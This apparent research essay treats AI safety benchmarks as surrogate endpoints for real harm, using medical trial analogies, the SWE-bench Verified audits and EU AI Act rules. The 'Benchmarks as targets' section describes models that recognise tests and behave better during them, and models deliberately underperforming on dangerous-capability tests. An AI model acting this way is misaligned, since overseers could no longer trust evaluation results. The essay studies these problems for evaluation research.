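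Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after matching them on overall refusal. The models still differed on 13 prompts by more than chance would explain. Scoring the three types of prompt separately reduced that number to one, but the separate scores could also have hidden real differences between the developers.

### What agreement can show

Even perfect agreement between two benchmarks would not show that either is linked to harm. Both might reflect models' general capability, or the scoring tendencies of the AI judge they use. These comparisons are also between whole models (the cross-system level in Schultzberg's scheme), but a decision about a safeguard depends on the effect of a change.

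Weak agreement is more informative, because two benchmarks that disagree cannot both predict the same outcome well. If their correlations with an outcome are a and b, the correlation r between them must be at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If both have the same correlation c with the outcome, this becomes r ≥ 2c² − 1, so c can be at most √((1 + r)/2).

| Correlation between the benchmarks | Highest correlation both can have with the outcome | Equivalent R² |
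|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The R-Judge and AgentHarm scores have a rank correlation of 0.02 with each other across 18 models, so they cannot both have a rank correlation above 0.71 with any single ranking of those models by the harm they do. Agreement between benchmarks does not guarantee any minimum correlation with harm, because two benchmarks that agree perfectly could both be unrelated to it.

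The two benchmarks might still each predict a different harm, for instance if one predicted deliberate misuse and the other missed warnings. Their disagreement would then not be evidence against either, but calling either score "safety" would be misleading. Similarly, Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as proof of bad tests, since a concept like bias may have several parts. Random error also lowers the correlation between scores, and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark.

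### Incident records as a true endpoint

The obvious true endpoint is actual harm. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident.

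The losses multiply, so if each of the six filters lets through 70 percent of cases, the database records 0.7⁶, or 12 percent, of the harms. If growing public interest raises two of the filters to 90 percent, recorded incidents go up by 65 percent although the amount of harm is the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns of this effect, and also that recorded incidents may fall as AI failures become routine and attract less coverage. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own disclosures of misuse, but those counts depend on how much the companies invest in detection and on criteria that may change over time.

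Most records also lack a denominator, the number of uses or users from which the incidents came. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both companies have very large numbers of users. If one product has 50 recorded incidents among 100 million users and another has 10 among 5 million, the first has five times as many incidents but a quarter as many per user.

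Definitions vary as well. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) creates one record per event, however many victims there were, and cautions that its counts do not estimate how common incidents are or how well safeguards work. People seldom report cases where a safeguard held. The registry still gives a rough check on what a benchmark covers. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases fall into only three of the registry's twelve deployment categories, so even a perfect score would give no direct evidence about the other nine.

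Incident records can still help identify which failures to look for. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children. The most common failures were misuse, poor governance and systems unsuited to their setting, which a test of the model alone would tend to miss. Defects in the model were less common. But the coders' agreement on the type of failure was only 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. Despite its title, the study does not compare incidents with benchmark scores.

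The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. A record may show that someone was harmed after following a chatbot's advice, but not how many similar people would have been harmed using a search engine or the chatbot's previous version. The open phase of the CAST heart-rhythm trial also lacked a comparison group.

New rules may improve incident reporting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents, whereas existing databases depend on public or voluntary reports. Regulators would still need to know how much the systems are used to calculate an incident rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting these figures from the organizations that deploy the systems.

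### How many uses would rule out a rare harm

Even with complete records, ruling out a rare harm would take many uses. Suppose a harm occurs independently in each use with probability p. The chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small and equals 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if observers see no harm in n uses, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, and they need about 300,000 uses to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. If they see the harm once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 470,000 uses.

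*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same calculation in reverse. A failure with a true rate of 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

Benchmarks are too small to show that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 uses. If a model passed all 400 HarmBench prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.75 percent, and that limit would apply only to requests like those in the benchmark. Even one in 100,000 is a lenient standard for a serious harm, because at that rate a service with 100 million uses a day would cause 1,000 such harms daily.

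Real uses are not independent, which makes the evidence weaker. If 10,000 people each contribute 30 similar uses that are either all safe or all unsafe, the 300,000 uses provide only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate is 30 in 100,000. Observers also have to notice the harm, and chat logs rarely include what the user did next. If observers detect only half of the cases, they need 600,000 uses instead of 300,000.

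Validating a benchmark is harder still, because researchers need to know how much the rate of harm changes from one version of a system to another. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall from one harm in 100,000 uses to one in 200,000, they would need about 6.3 million uses of each version. Ten comparisons, about as many as the colorectal cancer study had trials, would take 126 million uses. Large developers have that much traffic, but someone would have to find out which uses led to harm.

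### Near misses and staged tests

Researchers could count events that are more common than harm, such as near misses, which are failures that someone catches before they do damage. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes the equivalents in healthcare AI and content moderation as less standardized. Researchers could also run staged tests, which create the risky situation on purpose, so that they can choose the number of trials and compare models under the same conditions.

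Both are intermediate endpoints that can mislead. The rate of harm is the failure rate multiplied by the chance that a failure leads to harm, and a change to the system can lower one while raising the other. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors per million tasks and the people checking its work miss 1 percent of them, so one error causes harm. A new version makes only 50 serious errors, but the checkers trust it more and miss 4 percent, so two cause harm. Near misses fall from 99 to 48 while harm doubles, as in the surrogate paradox.

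The closest thing to a validation study in real use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. The predictions covered 20 categories, such as producing sexual content or lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main predictions before looking at the results from real use. They analysed three earlier releases in retrospect.

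They also tested the usual approach, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly seven times, about the same as chance, while the replayed conversations did so 12 times. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but this test compares changes in a score with changes in the real rate, which none of the three audits does.

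For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. They predicted that the model would misuse web search as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with old public conversations, the errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with agents' work as for other failures, so the method seems weakest for the most autonomous systems.

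These studies also measured misbehaviour rather than harm, and Williams and colleagues did not measure whether the bad replies hurt anyone. One of OpenAI's models graded both the replays and the real conversations, so any consistent grading error would affect both and could make the predictions look more accurate than they were.

Developers can also build staged tests from their own incidents. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and turned the failures it observed into tests. It reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Outsiders could estimate a trial-level association from such improvements if they had a test score and a rate of unsafe behaviour for each one. The link may weaken as developers optimize for the tests, a problem that *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) traces through 373 studies.

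Before anyone uses near misses or staged failures as surrogates for harm, researchers would have to show that changes which reduce them also reduce harm. For common, minor harms, a developer could test this by randomizing users to different versions and asking them later what happened. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, each comparison would again need millions of uses and a way to find the people affected.

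## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. The last column gives the strongest evidence about each surrogate, favourable or not.

| Case | Treatment | Surrogate | True endpoint | Randomized comparisons with both outcomes | Strongest validation evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | Rhythm drugs | Extra heartbeats | Death | 2 | Predicted patients' deaths; contradicted by the first trial |
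| HIV | Early zidovudine | CD4 count | AIDS or death | 1 (Concorde) | Predicted patients' outcomes; explained part of the benefit in other trials |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | Chemotherapy | Progression-free survival | Death | 10 | Trial-level R² of 0.98, or 0.55 without one small trial |
| Myeloma | Various drugs | Minimal residual disease | Progression or death | Up to 20 | Trial-level R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for progression, lower for death |
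| Headlines | New wording | AI rating of clarity | Clicks | 183 | Trial-level R² of 0.02 |
| Virology | Access to AI | Written test score | Completed laboratory tasks | 1 | One imprecise pair of effects |
| Medical questions | Access to AI | Exam score | Volunteers' decisions | 3, with a shared control group | Scores largely unrelated to users' results |
| Safety benchmarks | New model or safeguard | Safety score | Recorded harm | 0 | Comparisons with other benchmarks |

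The headline study has about nine times as many comparisons as the largest myeloma analysis, so AI evaluation can have more data than medicine. But in the AI rows, the number of comparisons falls as the outcome becomes more serious. Cancer researchers could count deaths because deaths were common among their patients. Serious harm is rare among AI users, so it is hard to detect, as rare side effects are in drug trials.

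All four medical surrogates predicted which patients would do badly, but they ranged from misleading to possibly excellent at predicting a treatment's effect. Prediction across individuals therefore did not distinguish the good surrogates from the bad ones. Safety benchmarks lack even that kind of evidence. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, can be compared with a validated one, so when two disagree, we can't tell which is wrong.

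In the medical study, people using AI did worse than the AI alone, as novices often did on written biology tests. Bean and colleagues cite similar results among professionals. In one study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than both groups. This suggests that a model's own score is generally a poor measure of uplift, although there are too few comparisons to estimate how poor.

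### Whether successive models form a class

Statins all lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme, so trials of several statins are good evidence about the next one. Schultzberg has to assume that past product changes resemble the next one in the same way, and he calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in size, training data, training method and tools all at once.

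Researchers can test the assumption by checking whether a relationship found in some models holds when they add others. In the audit of agent-safety benchmarks by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between one safety metric and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. By a rough calculation, a random sample of nine of the 20 would show a correlation that high less than 1 percent of the time. The true odds are less extreme, because the audit examined several correlations and large changes are more likely to be noticed. The correlation was also between two tests rather than between a test and an outcome. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that any small group of models represents the rest.

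*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators could earn confidence in their predictions about new models by building a good track record, but that there may be too few generations of models to build one before a model is dangerous.

Drug classes are less uniform than the statin example suggests. Immunotherapy drugs all act on the immune system, but their effects on progression and survival depended on whether patients also received chemotherapy. Many AI changes are much smaller than a new model, and some could plausibly form a class, such as adding the same filter to several models or revising a support assistant's instructions 50 times. The assumption that changes form a class is weakest for new frontier models, which are the changes regulators worry about most.

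### Products that change after testing

A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, but in the virology trial the treatment changed while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. They published their results six months after the final session. They also expect novices to get more out of AI as they become familiar with it, so even a model that stayed the same could become more useful to people like those in the trial.

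Medicine has this problem too, because the other treatments patients receive change over time. Progression-free survival became a weaker surrogate in colorectal cancer once patients had more treatments available after progression. Researchers need to measure the outcome before the product or its surroundings change too much. A company that waits seven days to count a customer's problem as resolved can run many experiments on one version of its assistant. Change is a much bigger obstacle when the outcome takes months to measure or is too rare to count.

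Regulators have also begun to allow for products that change. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* describes FDA guidance under which makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan" stating which changes they intend to make and how they will validate them. This suits a device whose maker can list its next few updates, but it would work less well for a frontier model, because developers often learn what a new model can do only by testing it.

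The same article cites a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. A benchmark could therefore stop predicting outcomes without anyone noticing.

### Harm by people who cannot be enrolled

The patients in a drug trial usually resemble the people who will take the drug, but someone planning a biological attack will not volunteer for a study. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. A trial measures an average, but the danger may come from a few unusually capable people. If one person in 1,000 could use AI to complete the work, a trial with 77 people in its AI group would have only a 7 percent chance of including such a person.

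Developers also ask more of a dangerous-capability test than doctors ask of a surrogate. A surrogate needs to predict a treatment's average effect, but a developer who argues that a model is safe because it failed a test must assume that nobody could cause the harm with a model that fails. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single alternative route to the harm invalidates this argument, so evaluators must understand the possible routes as well as attackers do, including attackers with a government's resources.

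Most safety benchmarks are not designed to detect such routes. Of the 210 benchmarks covered in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 170 test predefined risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 test for new forms of already anticipated risks, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

Evaluators can partly compensate by giving testers more access than an attacker would have. Barnett and Thiergart suggest testing models without safety training and letting testers train them further, while the public gets only monitored access. They think this could justify conclusions about misuse, but they see no comparable way to justify conclusions about AI systems that act harmfully on their own, because such a system might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered.

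This difference matters much less for harms to ordinary users. People who receive bad medical advice or faulty code can take part in a study, and a developer can follow them as doctors follow patients. Medicine must also study some harms without experiments, such as those of smoking, because doctors cannot randomly assign people to smoke.

### Benchmarks as targets

AI developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a tumour does not grow more slowly because a scan is due. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares the AI case with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognized emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. With AI, the deception can happen without any engineer intending it. Issues in Science and Technology reports direct evidence that frontier models can become aware that they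 are being evaluated.

The surrogate paradox can arise when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real uses and 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize, but never in tests it does recognize. If it recognizes half the tests, it misbehaves in 5 percent of all tests. A new version misbehaves in 12 percent of real uses and 12 percent of unrecognized tests, but it recognizes 90 percent of the tests, so it misbehaves in only 1.2 percent of all tests. The rate of misbehaviour in tests falls by about three-quarters, even though the new version behaves worse in real use.

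A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart list this among the reasons that a low score may not mean the model lacks the ability.

Drug companies also respond to what regulators measure, for instance by choosing drugs that improve an accepted surrogate. But they have no way to fit a drug in advance to the particular patients in its trial, whereas an AI developer can accidentally train a model on a benchmark's questions by collecting public web pages that contain them.

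### The rise and abandonment of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a leading measure of AI programming ability and lost that status within two years. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of a problem, and must write a patch (a change to the code) that fixes it. Hidden automated tests then check whether the patch works.

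Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one. It published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers soon began reporting scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores and urged others to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4 percent had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

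- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention. One required a function with a particular name, so correct solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems have no flaws, about 82 of the 500, or 16 percent, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organization, had estimated 5 to 10 percent. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent, only three points above the best score at the time.

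OpenAI also found that models from three developers could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these problems, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the option from the software's release notes.

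OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public problems, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of those problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems, even if it solved all the sound ones. Some broken problems had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

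### Contamination, faulty scoring and a changed link

Contamination means a model has seen the problems or solutions during training. It raises the score without a matching rise in ability, and new or private problems can remove it. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected such exposure. The audit shows that exposure happened and suggests that it helped, but doesn't establish how much of the six-point gain it explains. Six points is 30 problems, so the 31 that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved could account for much of the gain, depending on how many of them earlier models had also solved.

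Faulty scoring differs in that the flawed tests were there from the start. They mattered less when models failed most problems because they couldn't solve them. As models improved, flawed tests accounted for a larger share of the remaining failures. Correcting the tests would fix this, even if no one knew what the models had seen.

The link between score and ability could change even if the problems were secret and the tests perfect. If developers train models on many short, well-defined repairs, scores on such repairs may rise faster than the ability to do other programming work. Checking for this requires measuring the outcome itself.

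METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closest to one. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed patch to a project.) Four maintainers, who decide what goes into three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests.

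Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had been too lenient. Others worked but were badly written, and the tests were not meant to measure code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which is another reason not to assume that a given score means the same thing for every developer's models.

A gap of this kind does not show that the link changed over time, so METR also compared trends across five models released in 2024 and 2025. The share of patches that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These results are weak evidence that the link changed. The models also had only one attempt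 each and could not respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer normally would.

METR also checked for the opposite error, in which tests reject a valid patch, and found it in only one of 27 problems. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 19 percent. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from problems selected for being hard. OpenAI also counted tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR counted cases in which the tests did reject a correct patch written by an AI.

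### Where AI evaluation has the advantage

Companies can randomize users of a live product at little cost. In about two years, Upworthy ran far more experiments than cancer researchers could run on one surrogate. If comparisons are scarce for outcomes that appear in a company's records within days, it is mostly because companies choose not to run or publish more of them.

AI tests are also easy to repeat. A developer can ask a model the same questions many times, which greatly reduces random error in the score. It can also run a new benchmark on old models if it has kept them, so a developer with outcome data on 50 past changes could score all 50 on a benchmark written this week. A cancer researcher who thinks of a better blood test usually cannot apply it to a trial that ended ten years ago, unless someone stored the samples.

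AI can also help find faulty questions. For its SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI used AI agents to run tests and inspect the code, and it says such flaws are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago. The agents and a researcher who reviewed their findings identified 200 broken problems, while human engineers identified 249. The agents are therefore useful for screening, though they missed some of what the engineers found.

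Because new benchmarks are easy to try, a developer may find one that tracks the outcome only by luck. If a developer has ten past changes and tries 20 benchmarks that are independent of one another and unrelated to the outcome, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will have an R² above 0.4. The developer can guard against this by using some of the changes to choose a benchmark and the rest to check it, but with only ten changes, too few would be left for a useful check.

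## What a certification standard for AI proxies would require

Regulators and AI developers already use proxies to decide which models need extra scrutiny or safeguards. The main texts call for competent testing but do not require anyone to show that a proxy predicts the capability or harm it stands for.

### What current rules ask for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main proxy for this risk is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this category, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

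Compute is a convenient proxy because developers have to plan and reserve it in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. They usually know that a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it, and they must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of knowing.

The AI Act's *Recital 111* states that thresholds and benchmarks "should be strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, but neither the recital nor the article explains how strong the prediction must be or how anyone should check it. The true endpoint also changes over time, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced, so the European Commission must update it when necessary.

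The Act does provide ways to correct individual mistakes. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks the relevant capabilities, but bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category.

Developers of these models can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comes much closer to the language of surrogate endpoints. It requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results are calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for a model's behaviour outside the test. However, a developer may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. This information is useful,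 but a developer could provide it without comparing any score with an outcome.

The code also calls for a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. One of the uncertainties they must consider is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is the closest the code comes to requiring a record of past predictions, but it includes no instruction to compile one.

Elsewhere, the code allows developers to use benchmark scores to justify less testing. A new model needs no independent external evaluation if the developer can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To do so, the developer must show that the new model scores no higher on quick capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and have no other reason to think the risk has increased.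 In surrogate terms, the developer infers from the lack of an increase in S that T has not got worse, and the code does not require the developer to check whether that inference has worked before.

Developers also set their own capability thresholds. Barnett and Thiergart described how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did this in 2024. The companies identified ways a model could cause harm, designed proxy tasks, tried to get the model to complete them, and acted if it succeeded. For future models, they looked for precursor capabilities expected to appear before the dangerous ones. The process had no step for checking the proxy tasks against real outcomes. It also relied on the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability being large enough for someone to notice in time, and Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to predict its size.

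This is partly because the field is young. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found no standards for the quality of the evaluations that the Act had made compulsory. They proposed four requirements, and the code now includes three of them: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability thresholds but describes the benchmarks as still in development.

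### A candidate standard

A stricter standard could combine the methods that drug researchers and Schultzberg use. It would have six parts:

1. A named decision, harm and intervention class.
2. Paired effects on the proxy and the outcome from past changes in that class.
3. A threshold for the proxy, with a stated error rate.
4. An expiry date.
5. Random audits of decisions that rely on the proxy.
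6. A certifier who is independent of the developer.

Suppose a bank wants to revise the instructions for its AI customer assistant without running a randomized experiment each time. The harm is overdraft fees that customers could have avoided with better advice, counted over 30 days. A certificate might allow the bank to release a revision that raises the benchmark score by at least three points, provided the risk that the revision fails to reduce those fees is at most 10 percent. The certificate would not cover a change of underlying model or a different harm, such as customers falling for fraud.

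The certifier should define the class and list the eligible comparisons before seeing the results. Otherwise the bank could leave out revisions that raised the score but also raised fees, or redefine the class until the correlation looked strong.

The bank and the AI developer would have different responsibilities. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that developers supply evidence about capabilities and known limitations, and that organizations deploying a system justify using it in their own setting. The bank could not rely on a certificate that another bank earned with different customers and fees unless it showed that the relationship carried over.

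A certificate should have an expiry date, so that someone has to collect new evidence to renew it. An article in Issues in Science and Technology recommends sunset clauses that make a benchmark invalid unless evaluators periodically revalidate it. A certificate should lapse early if there are warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, evidence that the model trained on the test questions, or rising scores without better outcomes.

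Audits also need a target. Suppose an audit could show for certain whether a release had failed. The bank would then need to audit 29 randomly chosen releases and find no failures to be 95 percent confident that at most 10 percent of its untested releases fail. If it found one failure, it would need 46 audits in total. In practice, each audit is a noisy experiment, so the bank would need more audits or would have to check the average benefit instead.

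The case for an independent certifier is strongest when the harm is severe, the assumptions are contested, or the developer has a reason to want a particular answer. The EU code defines independence strictly, excluding anyone with a financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. But the code lets a developer proceed without an independent evaluator if it searches early, cannot find a qualified one, and takes the extra uncertainty into account. Certification should not allow this exception, because a developer without a certificate can still release the product after an ordinary experiment.

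### Ruling a danger out and showing that it is present

A proxy can be good enough to show that a model is dangerous without being good enough to rule the danger out. Showing danger requires that any model that passes the test can also do the dangerous task, while ruling it out requires that any model that can do the task will pass the test.

The two mistakes also do different amounts of harm. Suppose holding back a safe model causes a loss of 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 99. If the probability of danger is p, the expected loss is 99p for releasing the model and 1 − p for holding it back. These are equal when p is 0.01, so the developer should hold back even a model that is 98 percent likely to be safe. Requiring equal confidence in both directions would make sense only if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

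If a team accepts less risk of releasing a change that doesn't help, it can release far fewer changes based on the proxy alone. In Schultzberg's example of a support assistant, a 10 percent risk led to a threshold of 2.94 points, which 13.7 percent of changes passed. With a 1 percent risk, the threshold rises to 5.38 points and only 1.5 percent pass. The team can accept more risk when rejecting changes. With a 30 percent risk of rejecting a change that would have helped, it can reject any change that lowers the score by at least 1.26 points, which is about 22 percent of changes. It would still have to run experiments on the remaining 77 percent.

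The EU code's "similarly safe" rule uses benchmarks to rule out an increase in risk, so it should require the stricter kind of evidence. The rule's margin of error protects against noise in the scores, but a developer could measure two models' scores perfectly and still be wrong about which model is more dangerous. The other conditions help only if the developer can think of the relevant difference between the models.

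The compute threshold has a similar problem. It subjects models above it to extra duties, but it also provisionally clears those below, which avoid the duties unless someone finds another reason to apply them.

### How many comparisons a certificate would need

The certifier could borrow the German cut-off for drug surrogates, which requires the lower 95 percent limit of the trial-level correlation to reach 0.85. Fisher's transformation gives the number of comparisons this would take. It converts a correlation r into

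z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) across n independent comparisons. The cut-off of 0.85 becomes 1.256, and an observed correlation of 0.95 becomes 1.832. The gap of 0.576 must be at least 1.96 standard errors, so

n ≥ 3 + (1.96/0.576)² = 14.6,

or 15 comparisons. With an observed correlation of 0.90, the gap is only 0.216 and the certifier needs 86. If researchers ran two trials a year, as the METR post proposes for biology, and each trial supplied one comparison, this would take seven and a half years in the first case and 43 in the second.

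Even these figures are optimistic for planning a study. If the true correlation is 0.95, the observed correlation will fall below 0.95 about half the time, so a study with 15 comparisons has only an even chance of passing. The table also shows how many comparisons would give a 90 percent chance of passing.

| Correlation | Comparisons needed if the data show this correlation | Years at two a year | Comparisons for a 90% chance of passing if this is the true correlation | Years at two a year |
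|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7 | 3.5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 7.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
| 0.90 | 86 | 43 | 229 | 114.5 |

All these calculations assume that researchers know each effect exactly. In the virology trial, the log odds ratio had a standard error of about 0.7. If the true effects of different models had a standard deviation of about 0.7 too, half the variance between trials would be noise, and even a perfect proxy would show a correlation of only about √0.5 = 0.71. Correcting for the noise makes the estimated correlation less certain, so researchers would need more comparisons than the table shows.

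Testing several models in each trial would save time. If every trial randomized people to one of four models or to a control group without AI, two trials a year would supply eight comparisons. Researchers would reach 15 comparisons within two years and 86 within 11. They could include some older models to get a wider range of scores, since the leading models at any one time may be too similar to reveal a relationship.

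But comparisons that share a control group are not independent. If the control group happens to include unusually weak participants, all four models will look more helpful than they are. When the groups are the same size and their results are equally variable, the errors in any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, so four comparisons estimate the models' average effect only as precisely as 1.6 independent ones would. The loss of precision is different when estimating a correlation between S and T, and depends on how much the true effects vary, but Fisher's formula will usually make the estimated correlation look more precise than it is. The Oxford medical study has this problem because it compared three models with one control group.

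Doubling the size of the control group reduces the correlation between errors from one half to about a third. Giving each model its own control group removes the correlation but requires many more people. The original virology trial had 153 people, but detecting a doubling of its success rate takes about 425 per group. At that size, testing four models would need 2,125 people with a shared control group and 3,400 with separate ones.

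### Full certification for frequent outcomes

A company that can run experiments on its users could reach these numbers much more easily. With 100 suitable experiments a year, it would have 86 comparisons within a year and 229 within three. The outcome must be common enough to measure in each experiment, and the changes must be similar enough to form a class. Overdraft fees, repeat calls to a helpline and abandoned applications could all be suitable outcomes.

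A company that can measure the outcome in only a week may have little use for a certificate and might sensibly keep testing everything. If the support assistant's score had a true correlation of exactly 0.85 with the outcome, the team could skip only about 28 percent of its experiments at a 10 percent risk, and audits would use up some of that saving.

Replacing experiments with a certified benchmark is more valuable when each experiment takes months, or when waiting leaves users with a worse product. Certification would also help outsiders such as regulators, who can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether a three-point gain makes any difference to customers. They could compare the gain with a certified threshold that had been tested against customer outcomes. Certification is feasible for frequent outcomes, but the regulator must make sure the benchmark is validated against an outcome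 it cares about, because a company has much more reason to validate against sales than against avoidable fees.

### Provisional reliance with later confirmation

When an outcome is measurable but rare or slow to appear, a regulator could accept a proxy provisionally and require confirmation later, as the FDA does under accelerated approval. *A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap* (Gilbert, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this for vaccines against group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can kill young infants. One to three in every 1,000 newborns develop invasive disease, so a trial that counted cases might need hundreds of thousands of participants. In 2018, FDA advisers concluded that a particular antibody level was reasonably likely to predict a vaccine's protection.

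The method works like the surrogate index but adds a safety margin. Researchers estimate the risk of disease at each antibody level in unvaccinated people, then use those risks to predict the vaccine's effect in a randomized trial that measures antibodies. They lower the estimate in case Prentice's condition fails or the link between antibodies and disease differs between the two studies. Regulators would agree in advance on a minimum benefit, and the vaccine would pass only if the lower end of the resulting range exceeded it.

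Suppose the predicted risk is 2 in 1,000 without the vaccine and 0.5 in 1,000 with it, a reduction of 75 percent. If vaccinated infants might have up to twice the risk predicted from their antibodies, the reduction could be as low as 50 percent, before allowing for sampling error. The vaccine would pass if the agreed minimum reduction were 30 percent and the sampling error were small, but not if the minimum were 60 percent.

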